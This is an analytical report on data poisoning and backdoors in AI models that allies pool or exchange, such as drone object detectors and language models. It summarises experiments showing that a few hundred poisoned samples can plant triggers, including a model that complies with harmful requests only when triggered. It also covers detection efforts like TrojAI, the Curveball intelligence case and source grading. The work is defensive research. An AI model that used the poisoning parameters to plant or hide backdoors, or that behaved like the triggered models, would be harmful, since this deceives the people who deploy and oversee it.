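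All these methods treat unusual updates as suspicious, but an honest ally may have unusual data. Suppose only State C has pictures of a rare air-defence radar. For a parameter that matters in recognising it, States A, B and D send changes of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.02, while State C sends 0.80. The weighted average is about 0.08, but the median is 0.015, so most of State C's contribution to recognising the radar is lost. Tuor and colleagues' screening could have the same effect, since a benchmark model trained without pictures of the radar may produce a high loss on every one.

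Bhagoji and colleagues warn that a server with very strict limits may flag honest updates as abnormal. They also spread the data evenly among their partners, which makes a malicious update easier to pick out. Allies' data will be less evenly spread, so a coalition would have to set looser limits or reject more honest contributions. Rejecting those from State C's radar would defeat much of the purpose of working together.

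A coalition could reduce this conflict by having people examine unusual updates before the server discards them. State C could explain that it has the radar and show a few pictures to prove it. That would take time, and State C would have to reveal some of the data it had meant to keep at home. The programme's researchers suggested encrypting the exchange so that partners need not reveal their parameters to each other, but encryption worsens the conflict because it is harder to detect anything unusual in State D's update if the server cannot read it.

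### The 2023 AUKUS trial

Allies have since exchanged models outside the laboratory. Dstl, which had helped to run DAIS ITA, organised a trial at Upavon Airfield in England for the AUKUS security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. Officials from the three countries watched it on 28 April 2023. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023), the three countries swapped AI models and used them on one another's drones. The UK Government's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) adds that the drones worked as a swarm to detect and track military targets in real time.

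The drones also retrained their models in flight. The US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* (2023) calls this "live collaborative retraining", which sounds like federated learning. However, the announcements do not explain what the drones sent each other. The Australian account does not describe how a country checked a model before putting it on its own aircraft.

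A country that receives a finished model from an ally has even less to inspect than the server in a federated system, which receives every update. The country can test the model on its own pictures and search it for backdoors, though the search is difficult. Retraining in flight leaves little time for either, and any tests the country ran before take-off were on an earlier version.

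## Experiments on how little poison is enough and whether it can be found

An ally that receives a finished model, as the AUKUS countries did at Upavon, can test it but may know little about the data behind it. The danger to the ally depends on how much of that data an attacker must poison to plant a backdoor. Laboratory experiments suggest that a tiny fraction is often enough, whereas somebody would probably notice if a tenth of the data were corrupted. The results are much less consistent for images than for text.

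### 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment, in which researchers poisoned the text used to train 72 language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. Most of the researchers worked at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI) or the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

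The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half or twice the standard amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and ran every combination three times.

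A poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers wanted the model to write normally until it met the phrase and then produce nonsense. This is a fairly harmless backdoor, which they chose because they could measure it during training. Their measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log pₜ)

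Here T is the number of tokens and pₜ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. If every token had a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity would be 10. The researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

None of the models trained with 100 poisoned documents acquired a working backdoor. With 250 documents, models of all four sizes did, and the average rise in perplexity passed 200 by the end of training. According to the charts in Anthropic's summary of the work, the rise was about 240 in the smallest model and 400 to 500 in the two largest. With 500 documents, the final rise was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

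The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 percent of the largest's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

The researchers then taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared. They varied the poison rate from 0.1 to 5 percent. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on, and hardly at all on how much clean text came between them.

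The same thing happened in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers train a language model on a smaller set of examples to make it useful and safe. When the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80 percent, whether the whole set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They fitted a curve to these results:

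success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^b)

Here n is the size of the set and b is the number of poisoned examples. On this curve, increasing the size of the set from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success by only about a sixth. The curve describes one experiment, and the researchers warn that other equations would fit nearly as well.

In another fine-tuning experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters learned to comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger. It refused them almost every time when the trigger was missing or slightly wrong, so it would have passed an ordinary safety test.

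The study has important limits. Its backdoors were simple, and its largest model, with 13 billion parameters, is small by current standards. The researchers also did not show that a backdoor from early training would survive the full process that turns a language model into a product. In their simplified version of that process, it mostly did not. A hundred corrective examples cut the GPT-3.5 backdoor's success rate to below 30 percent, and similar training almost eliminated the backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

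That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the researchers knew what the backdoor did and trained against exactly that, using German questions with English answers. A coalition that did not know whether it had a backdoor would not know which corrective examples to write.

### Why a fixed number is worse than a fixed share

If a backdoor needed a fixed share of the data, allies could protect themselves by pooling more data. At 0.1 percent, an intruder would need 1,000 poisoned images in a pool of one million and 10,000 in a pool of ten million. If all 10,000 had to come through State D, which contributes 50,000 images, one in five of its images would have to be poisoned.

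If 250 poisoned images were enough in either pool, the extra nine million images in the larger one would make the poison harder to find without hindering the intruder. An inspector who drew 1,000 images at random would miss all 250 about 78 percent of the time in the smaller pool and more than 97 percent of the time in the larger one.

Clean data does not dilute the poison, even though each of the N examples in a dataset counts for only 1/N of the average loss. Training software works through the data in small batches and adjusts the model after each one. A larger dataset means more batches, but a batch with a poisoned example in it still produces much the same adjustment. Clean examples do little to reverse that adjustment because, as with the yellow triangles, they do not contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of separate adjustments matters most, because putting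 more poison into each batch made each poisoned example less effective.

Later work partly supports this. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times to take a hidden action alongside its normal work, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. Whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. However, it never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750, even when those made up nearly half the data. So 250 is not a universal threshold, and more complicated behaviour may need more examples.

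*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for a subtler kind of poison, which gave a model a general fondness for something, such as the United Kingdom. 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000, so the poisoned share mattered. The two results may well be compatible. A general preference affects many of the model's answers, so clean examples keep counteracting it, whereas they have nothing to counteract when the poison depends on a rare trigger.

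If that explanation is right, pooling clean pictures from States A, B and C should dilute an attempt to make the model slightly worse at recognising all howitzers. It would do little against an attack that relies on an unusual panel fitted to a howitzer.

Two other studies from 2026 complicate any estimate of how much poison is enough. *Pick Your Poison* kept the model, the trigger and the number of poisoned examples the same and changed only the choice of examples to poison. Success rates ranged from 3 to 80 percent. A defender who tests a model's resistance with randomly chosen poison could therefore be badly misled.

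*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports more encouraging results for software agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. The researchers poisoned 0.1 percent of the early training data and then trained the models further. The attack mostly failed, though less often in the larger model. With the more effective of two attack designs, the backdoor went off at least once in 32 attempts on roughly 10 to 13 percent of tasks in a model with 4 billion parameters, and on 1 to 2 percent in one with 0.6 billion.

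### Poisoned pictures

Image models can be just as easy to poison. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training pictures. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, or 50 pictures, the backdoor worked 87 percent of the time in one model design and less than 1 percent in two others. At 1 percent, it worked more than 91 percent of the time in all six designs. In one design, raising the poison rate from 0.4 to 1 percent increased the success rate from under 2 percent to over 99 percent.

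In a coalition, one poisoned pool could therefore give State A a backdoored model and State B a clean one, just because they chose different designs. State A would learn little about its own model from State B's clean test result.

Ordinary accuracy hardly changed in those tests, so it does not reveal the poisoning. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports similar results for simpler models that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Backdoors worked at least 96 percent of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes backdoors that researchers have put into classifiers for satellite and aerial images.

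Military drones need object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a scene and name it. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) describes a detector with a backdoor that responds to a pattern printed on a T-shirt. The attack had a success rate of 58 percent at a poison rate of 1 percent, 78 percent at 2 percent and 85 percent at 5 percent. Raising the poison rate to 50 percent increased the success rate to only 90 percent.

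*TransCAB* (2022) is more worrying for anyone who relies on inspectors, because a person checking the annotations on its poisoned images would find them correct. It poisoned 20 of 14,041 images, or 0.14 percent. The trained detector then failed to see people wearing a particular blue T-shirt in about 90 percent of cases, across 16 videos shot indoors and outdoors, but still found other people and objects about as well as before.

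Success again depended on the choice of images, ranging from 59 to 94 percent when the researchers picked the 20 at random. Poison made for one detector worked 86 percent of the time on a closely related design but only 36 percent of the time on a quite different one. When the researchers tried an existing tool for spotting manipulated images, it missed between 29 and 100 percent of the poisoned ones, depending on its settings. The setting that caught the most also rejected more than half of the clean images.

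### From T-shirts to tanks

Unlike a trigger phrase in text, a physical trigger looks different from every distance and angle. Researchers who edit a trigger into their test pictures avoid this problem, but *BadDet+* (2026) notes earlier findings that such artificial triggers work poorly in the physical world. According to *CIS-BA* (2025), research on backdoors in object detection was still at an early stage in late 2025.

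Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, trained a detector with a small square trigger in the top left corner of the poisoned images. When the trigger appeared there again at the same size, the backdoor worked up to 87 percent of the time. When they moved the trigger around the picture, the average success rate fell to about 4 percent, and changing its size also weakened the backdoor. An ordinary mug was a much more reliable trigger after they trained the detector on views of it from different angles and distances.

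An enemy has little control over the altitude of the drone that photographs its tanks. If a seven-metre tank is 70 pixels long in the picture, a half-metre panel is only five pixels wide. Dust, shadow or a thermal camera might hide it completely. This makes an attack through decoys and painted vehicles harder than the T-shirt experiments suggest. These limits matter less to an insider who can add pictures of the trigger at many sizes and angles.

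*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) describes the most direct military test, in which the attack was much less successful. The researchers worked at TNO, a Dutch research organisation that does defence work. They collected 1,456 pictures of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars, and tried to make a detector label everything a military truck when a picture contained a coloured patch.

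At a poison rate of 20 percent, the attack worked at most 10 percent of the time. At 40 percent it reached 52 percent in one test, but the detector's F1 score on clean pictures fell from 94 to about 72, a drop any competent tester would notice. The detector was also misclassifying many pictures that had no patch, so the researchers could not tell how much of the apparent success came from the backdoor rather than from ordinary errors.

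The TNO result is good evidence that a crude attack on a small military dataset can fail, but it does not show that a military pool is safe below 20 percent. The dataset was so small that 20 percent of it was fewer than 300 pictures. The attack also tried to change the annotation of every object in the scene, whereas the 20 images in *TransCAB* hid one kind of person. The result therefore reveals little about a careful attack on a million images.

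Poison can do damage without a trigger or a false annotation. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) reports an experiment on a public US collection of radar images of military vehicles. The researchers left the vehicles unchanged but gave each type its own pattern of background noise. The model learned to use the background as a clue. It scored 99.86 percent on test images altered in the same way and 82.18 percent on the originals.

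A test set from the same source as the training data can hide the fault it is meant to reveal, so a receiving ally should test with some pictures it took itself.

These experiments give allies good reason to expect that a small share of poison can be enough to plant a backdoor in a model trained on military imagery, and that neither high accuracy nor correct annotations rule one out. The figure of 250 documents does not apply to images, because it comes from text with a perfectly repeatable trigger, and a document of 1,680 tokens has no obvious equivalent in pictures. Image models also usually train on each picture, including the poisoned ones, many times.

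It is unclear whether images follow the fixed-number pattern. The image experiments mostly varied the poison rate within a dataset of fixed size, so the number and share of poisoned images rose together. To separate the two, someone would have to poison the same number of images in a small dataset and a large one. For a coalition deciding whether to merge its collections, this is probably the most useful experiment that researchers have yet to do.

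### Looking for 1,000 images in a million

In the four-state example, if the intruder in State D's network poisons 1,000 pictures this time, they make up 0.1 percent of the pool and 2 percent of State D's contribution. That might well be plenty, since 20 pictures were enough in *TransCAB* and 50 were enough for some CIFAR-10 models.

If a share p of the pictures is poisoned and an inspector draws n of them at random, the chance of missing all the poison is about

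(1 − p)ⁿ

If the inspector draws 1,000 pictures from the whole pool, he or she should find one poisoned picture on average, but has a 37 percent chance of finding none. The table shows how many pictures the inspector would have to draw for a 95 percent chance of including at least one that is poisoned.

| Poisoned pictures | Share of the pool | Share of State D's data | Draws needed from the pool | Draws needed from State D |
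|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% | about 3,000 | about 150 |
| 250 | 0.025% | 0.5% | about 11,900 | about 600 |
| 20 | 0.002% | 0.04% | about 139,000 | about 7,000 |

At 30 seconds a picture, one person would need nearly 1,160 hours to check all 139,000 pictures in the pool. State D supplied 7,000 of them, a twentieth of the pool, so knowing to check only those cuts the work to about 58 hours.

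This assumes that the inspector recognises poison on sight. If the inspector recognises only one poisoned picture in ten, p in the formula falls to a tenth of its value and the number of draws needed rises about tenfold. If the annotations are correct and the trigger is an ordinary object, the inspector might examine a poisoned picture and still approve it.

Software can check every picture, but it raises false alarms. *RPP* (2026) compares several programs for finding poisoned images. Against a simple attack, one caught 97.8 percent of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 2.8 percent of the clean ones. If it did as well on the four states' pool, it would flag 978 of the 1,000 poisoned pictures and nearly 28,000 clean ones, so only about one flagged picture in 30 would be poisoned. On State D's data alone, it would flag the same 978 and about 1,370 clean pictures. Two in five of the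 flagged pictures would be poisoned, and a small team could check them all.

Those figures are for an easy attack. Against the hardest one in the comparison, the same program caught 9.3 percent of the poison and flagged 26.7 percent of the clean pictures, which is worse than picking pictures at random. Programs can also struggle when some categories are much rarer than others, as is bound to happen in military collections. One program caught every poisoned picture from the simple attack in a balanced dataset, but in a very uneven dataset it caught only 67 percent and flagged more than half the clean pictures.

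The TNO researchers built a filter for conspicuous patches. It uses a model trained to compress and rebuild everyday photographs. The model rebuilds an unfamiliar patch badly, so the filter looks for the small square in each picture with the largest error. Given one poisoned and one clean picture from the military collection, it ranked the poisoned one as more suspicious about 94 percent of the time. Because the model learned from everyday photographs, a coalition would not need a large set of military pictures known to be clean. But the filter looks for things that do not belong in a photograph, so it would probably do much worse against a metal panel or a camouflage net.

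Draganov and colleagues tried 11 filters and other data-level defences on their text, and none reliably stopped the poison, even when they gave the filter an exact description of how the attack worked. They recommend combining provenance with checks on the dataset as a whole and audits of the trained model.

### TrojAI and the search inside the model

In 2019 IARPA, the research agency under the US Director of National Intelligence, announced TrojAI, a programme to find backdoors, which it calls "Trojans", in models after training. The work began in 2020. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that many organisations get models from outside suppliers and have little or no access to the training data. An ally that receives a finished model is in much the same position.

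The programme worked as a series of competitions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology and other evaluators trained many models, some clean and some with backdoors. Research teams submitted software to predict whether each model had a backdoor. The evaluators ran this software on models hidden from the teams and posted the results on a public leaderboard that outside researchers could also enter.

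The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered several language tasks, object detection (July 2022), software that detects malicious PDF files, game-playing agents, network traffic and finally large language models (April 2024). From 2024, in some rounds the teams were also asked to repair models, because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical.

This work produced two main detection methods. **Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without showing it any pictures. It is quick, takes little compute, and works best on small models when the tester has a reference set of similar models for comparison. In large models, a backdoor's effect on the parameters is hard to distinguish from other variation.

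**Trigger inversion** starts from an answer the model can give and searches for a change to the input that produces it. For the yellow triangle, the software would search for the smallest change that makes the model call any tank a "civilian truck". That should require repainting much of the tank if the model is clean, but only adding a small triangle if it is poisoned. A category that takes an unusually small change to reach is therefore suspicious, and the change found gives the tester a rough picture of the trigger.

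Reese and colleagues judge that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, especially as models got larger. But it needs a lot of computing, because the software has to repeat the search for many possible targets. The software also has to search for the right kind of trigger, since a program that looks for small patches may not find a backdoor that responds to a vehicle parked beside a burnt-out wreck.

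Methods that worked on images often failed on language, and the programme's teams had to do a lot of work to adapt them. Reese and colleagues call the traditional methods obsolete for large language models, since there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an idea instead of a phrase. A military assistant that reads reports from several allies would therefore be harder to check than a drone's object detector.

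The teams also found backdoors that nobody had planted, which Reese and colleagues call "natural Trojans". They come from shortcuts learned in training, such as treating summer grass as part of a tank, and an enemy who discovers one can use it. An alarm from the software therefore does not prove sabotage. In a coalition, State A could accuse State D of poisoning the pool when the real cause was a shortage of winter pictures.

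Removing a backdoor was harder than finding one. Teams tried rejecting suspicious inputs, cleaning inputs before they reached the model, and correcting the model itself. One established correction is to prune parts of the model that stay inactive on clean pictures and may serve only the backdoor. Such methods can reduce the danger, but Reese and colleagues say nobody can be sure the model is completely clean afterwards. They regard removing a backdoor without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem.

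Reese and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body test models before using them in critical systems. They advise against relying on any single safeguard, and recommend combining careful data sourcing with checks on where models came from, filters on inputs and continuous monitoring for odd behaviour. After spending years on inspecting finished models, the government was recommending that buyers also look into the supply chain.

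### What a receiving ally can learn from the finished model

If State A uses its own photographs to test a model from State B, as Britain could with models trained on Ukraine's platform, it can find general weaknesses, such as poor results in snow, and spot a model that depends on the background. These faults are probably more common than sabotage, so the tests are worth doing even if they never find a backdoor.

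A search for triggers can also give a useful positive result. If the software finds that a small yellow triangle makes the model label tanks as trucks, State A can print the triangle, put it on a real tank and check whether the model mislabels it. State A should not use the model until somebody has explained the result.

A negative result is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that certain software did not find certain kinds of trigger. How reassuring this is depends on how often the software finds backdoors in similar poisoned models. State A could measure this by poisoning some models of its own and running the same search on them. *Pick Your Poison* suggests that it should choose strong poison for this test, since random choices may give a misleading result.

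The finished model also contains no reliable evidence of who poisoned it. Even if investigators reconstructed the triangle perfectly, they could not trace it to State D, let alone to the annotator or intruder responsible. They need the training pictures and a record of where they came from to do that.

Such a record would also make other tests possible. State B could train a second model on the 950,000 pictures that did not come from State D, and run both models on the same drone footage. When a tank with a triangle drives past, the full model would label it "civilian truck" and the second model would label it "tank", so nobody would have to know about the triangle beforehand. Their labels would also differ for innocent reasons, most often on equipment that only State D had photographed, so people would need to review the differences. Training a second model is expensive, and checking every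 contributor this way would take four such models.

Investigators who have found some of the poison have a better chance of identifying the rest. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), a defender received examples marked as containing the trigger or not, comparable to those the attacker had used. For three well-known attacks on language models, the defender learned to recognise the trigger about as accurately as the attacker's own model did. But the reported results are for 10,000 triggered examples. An inspector who has found three odd pictures of tanks has far fewer, and would need to know which other pictures the same people had handled.

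## The Curveball case, an allied source the users could not check

Inspectors tracing a suspect picture need to know where it came from, and an ally may refuse to tell them. American analysts had this problem before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nearly everything they believed about Iraq's mobile biological weapons plants came from an informant in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made the plants up. German intelligence would not let the Americans question him.

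Two official inquiries reconstructed what happened. The Senate Intelligence Committee published its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* in 2004, and the WMD Commission, a presidential panel often called the Silberman-Robb Commission, published its *Case Study* in March 2005. Neither published version identifies the informant or the country that held him. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) gives the name CBS News reported, Rafid Ahmed Alwan, and says he arrived in Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum.

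### From Munich to Washington

Officers of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, questioned Curveball. He answered in English and Arabic, and interpreters translated his answers into German. The BND gave the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that dealt with human sources. Defense HUMINT officers translated the results into English and sent them to other American agencies. A CIA analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the translation had led to some misunderstandings. As late as January 2003, the CIA was still trying to get transcripts of the Germans' questions and Curveball's replies.

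Defense HUMINT sent out 95 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001, and the CIA issued five more in 2000. The reports described seven mobile plants, one of which had supposedly begun production as early as 1997.

Nobody on the American side took responsibility for checking Curveball himself. Defense HUMINT told the WMD Commission that it was only a "conduit", and that analysts validated a source by finding his information credible. But analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically possible, and it was both. American contractors confirmed the design worked, and UN inspectors had found Iraqi documents discussing mobile fermentation. The commission thought Defense HUMINT should also have tried to find out whether Curveball had the access he claimed, what he wanted, and whether a hostile service controlled him.

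The official wording became more certain over time. In December 2000, analysts wrote that a single credible source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By September 2002, CIA director George Tenet was telling senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units, although Curveball's last pre-war report had gone out a year earlier. In October, the agencies' joint National Intelligence Estimate expressed "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons.

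The estimate also called Curveball "credible". The commission believes its drafters meant only that his reports were technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would have taken it as a judgment of the man. (The Admiralty code grades the two separately.)

### Where the doubts stopped

Several people did have doubts about Curveball before the estimate came out:

| When | Who had doubts | What troubled them | Who heard |
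|---|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A US Defense Department specialist, the only American intelligence official to meet Curveball before the war | He had a bad hangover, and spoke excellent English although the Germans had said he spoke none | CIA weapons analysts, informally |
| Early 2001 | The BND | He was "out of control" and they could not find him | CIA officers and weapons analysts, but no analysts at other agencies |
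| 2001 | Two foreign services | Satellite pictures showed a wall where he said the trailers drove through | US analysts, most of whom decided the wall was temporary |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service that received his reports | His accounts were inconsistent and he behaved like a fabricator, though they still believed much of what he said | CIA weapons analysts, who remained confident |

DIA's own biological weapons analysts had also noted inconsistencies. The officer who collected the reports could not tell the Senate committee whether anyone had followed up on them.

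A more serious warning may have come in the autumn of 2002. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, said a German intelligence representative told him over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and possibly a fabricator, and that the Germans would deny this if asked. According to Prados, Tenet later wrote that the representative remembered warning only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. Even that warning should have been enough to remove "high confidence" from the estimate.

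Drumheller passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other sources. Some officials who knew Curveball was unreliable did not know how much depended on him.

In December, an aide to the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, called a meeting to settle the matter. One of Drumheller's officers argued that nobody had vetted Curveball, and that he had become less forthcoming after getting the German equivalent of a green card. A CIA weapons analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed, accurate and supported by another source, and apparently won the argument. The aide's summary listed the reasons for believing Curveball and mentioned only towards the end that the Germans might be downgrading their own assessment.

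On 27 January 2003, the CIA's station in Germany reported that the Germans had been unable to verify Curveball's information. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the information to the UN Security Council on 5 February. Drumheller says he had warned both McLaughlin and Tenet, and both deny it. The commission did not settle who was right, but it found that the criticism became less pointed in writing and as it moved up the CIA. It found no evidence that anyone had passed the criticism to Powell.

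### False corroboration

The estimate cited multiple sources for its claim about the mobile plants, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports on them and three other people had supplied one each.

All three sources were weak. An Iraqi asylum seeker had described transportable facilities in June 2001, but he took it back in October 2003. A defector from the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group, turned out to be a fabricator. Another man's report mentioned fermentation units on trucks and railway cars, but the CIA later discovered that he was not the direct source, and the foreign service that had supplied the information would not say who was.

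Analysts also treated satellite pictures as corroboration. The pictures showed the sites Curveball had described, with buildings that could hold his trailers, but no trailers. Drumheller's officer pointed out at the December meeting that this showed only that Curveball had been to a site, not that he knew of any weapons work there. UN inspectors visited the site with the wall four days after Powell's speech and found that the wall was permanent.

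When coalition forces found two suspicious trailers in Iraq in the spring of 2003, officials showed Curveball photographs of them. He picked out components like those he had described, and the CIA presented the trailers as evidence of a weapons programme. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

Agreement among allies was not much better evidence. The aide's summary noted that several services had met in 2001 and judged Curveball's core reporting "reliable", but they were all judging the same man's story. The commission warned of **circular reporting**, in which services unknowingly rely on the same source and then treat each other's reports as confirmation. It thought extensive sharing of such reports partly explained why Western services had seemed so unanimous about Iraq.

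### A fabrication notice without a recall

The case of the Iraqi National Congress defector shows how a correction can fail even after an agency has caught a fabricator. A DIA officer who questioned him in early 2002 thought he had been coached and had embellished much of his account. The report DIA sent out in March omitted both suspicions, described him as "considered reliable" and noted that he had passed a polygraph. It concerned mobile research laboratories, not production plants, and he did not know exactly what research they did.

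In May 2002, DIA issued a fabrication notice warning other agencies that his information was unreliable and partly invented. It did not recall the report, which stayed in analysts' databases with no warning attached. To avoid using the report, an analyst had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from the man named in the notice, which was not always obvious from the text.

Analysts began using his information again in July. It appeared in the October estimate and then in Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings held to check the speech, but said he had not realised the information came from this defector.

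According to the commission's endnotes, the claim had also come back through the press, when the estimate's drafters took it from a *Vanity Fair* article that quoted the defector without naming him. The Senate committee found that the estimate did name him. If so, someone could have caught the error by checking his name against past notices.

Defense HUMINT later began reissuing a fabricator's reports with the warning attached. But in 2005 the agencies still had no system for tracking which sources each finished assessment had used, so they could not easily tell which assessments a discredited report had affected.

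### A hundred reports and a million pictures

The comparison with training data has limits. An analyst could read all of Curveball's reports in a few days, and officials argued about him by name, but nobody will debate a single tank picture among a million. An analyst who learns that ten reports came from the same man can discount nine of them, whereas training software normally counts every copy. On the other hand, an ally can test a model on photographs of its own tanks, while the CIA could not go and look for Curveball's trailers before the war.

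Circular reporting could be a serious problem for a pooled dataset. Suppose that, before the four states set up their pool, State D had given its 500 poisoned tank pictures to States B and C, and all three then contributed them. The pool would hold 1,500 poisoned pictures, apparently from three independent sources. A second model trained without State D's contribution would still learn the backdoor from the 1,000 copies supplied by States B and C. The two models would behave alike, so comparing them would no longer expose the backdoor and would wrongly clear State D.

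Software can easily find exact copies, but cropped or recompressed ones are harder to match. The coalition therefore needs a record of who first collected each picture, as well as who contributed it.

Errors can also spread to data that the original source never touched. Some CIA analysts were coming to think that Iraq had few chemical weapons, until Curveball's reports on biological weapons changed their minds. The commission calls this "layering", building one judgment on another without carrying the uncertainty forward. Something similar would happen if State B used a model trained on the pool to propose annotations for its new photographs, and people approved them too readily. State D's false annotations would spread to State B's photographs, and later checks would find that the two countries' annotations agreed.

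Corrections are harder still. The CIA and DIA recalled all of Curveball's reports in 2004, but by March 2005 the CIA's weapons centre had not published a new assessment of Iraq's biological weapons programme. Recalling the reports had not changed the conclusions drawn from them. Similarly, deleting bad pictures from a pool such as Ukraine's platform does not change the models already trained on them, so a warning is of little use without a log of which models used them.

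### The case for hiding a source

Germany had respectable reasons for refusing access to Curveball, though the refusal looks bad in hindsight. CIA officers warned that exposing him would get the family he had left in Iraq killed. Foreign services also feared leaks from Washington. Allies would probably share much less if they had to identify every source, and the commission acknowledged that their reports are sometimes the only information the United States has.

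The same is true of military pictures. If State C had to disclose where and how it photographed a rare air-defence radar, it might withhold the pictures, and the pool would lose the kind of data it was set up to provide.

Users do not always need a source's name, though. The Americans needed to know whether several reports came from one person, how he knew what he claimed to know, and whether the Germans had verified any of it. The Germans could have told them this without identifying him. In a pooled dataset, fixed codes for cameras, units and annotators, like those suggested for Ukraine's platform, could let users see whether several records came from the same source. A short statement from the contributor about what it had checked would help with the other two questions.

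Such a statement is reliable only if the contributor is candid. According to Drumheller, the Germans would have denied their doubts to avoid embarrassment, which is a much worse reason for secrecy than protecting a family. In late 2004, the BND still officially stood by Curveball's reporting.

More information might not have changed minds either. CIA weapons analysts saw many of the warnings and went on believing him. Most of them eventually stopped after travel records showed that he was outside Iraq in 1998 at the time he claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident at a plant.

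As a compromise, a contributor could let a few trusted inspectors from its partners see the identities behind the codes when there is a specific reason for suspicion. The Germans finally allowed the CIA to question Curveball in March 2004, although several senior BND officers had threatened to resign if they did. Curveball could not explain how the trailers he had described had got past the wall.

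## Grading contributors by the Admiralty code

Under the Admiralty code, the drafters of the October 2002 estimate would have had to grade Curveball and his reports separately instead of calling him "credible". Britain's Naval Intelligence Division developed the code during the Second World War, and NATO forces still use it. An evaluator gives each report a letter for its source and a number for its content:

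| Letter | Source | Number | Item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The evaluator should choose the letter and the number separately. The letter depends mainly on the source's record, and the number on whether the report makes sense, fits other information and, above all, has independent confirmation. For example, a known liar's report might get E1 if two independent sources confirm it.

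The grades F and 6 mean that the evaluator has no basis for a judgment, so they are not the lowest grades on their scales. NATO's 2003 standard implied an F for any source nobody had used before. An evaluator grading Curveball honestly in 2000 would probably have chosen F3, because the Americans had never vetted him and his story was plausible but unconfirmed.

### What officers do with the code

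In practice, officers have trouble keeping the two judgments apart. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied the grades on field reports from a US Army exercise. Samet (1975) recounts in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* that fewer than half of the reports had grades. In 87 percent of those that did, the letter and the number matched (A with 1, B with 2, and so on). B2 alone made up 74 percent.

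Some matching between the letter and the number is reasonable. If an officer knows only who sent a report, the sender's record is the best guide to whether it is true. But then the number adds nothing to the letter, and when three reports in four are graded B2, the grade hardly helps anyone decide which to doubt.

In a follow-up, Baker and Mace compared the grades that officers on an intelligence course gave with the answers their instructors considered correct. The officers chose a different letter about one time in seven and a different number about half the time. A flow diagram that led them through the decision with simple questions did not help.

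Samet then tested how readers interpreted the grades. Thirty-seven US Army captains near the end of a course for military intelligence officers did most of the tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task they saw 100 pairs of reports, each pair warning of an attack on one of two camps. One report in each pair had the better letter and the other had the better number, such as A3 against C1. The captains chose the report with the better number 72 percent of the time in the first session and 78 percent in the second.

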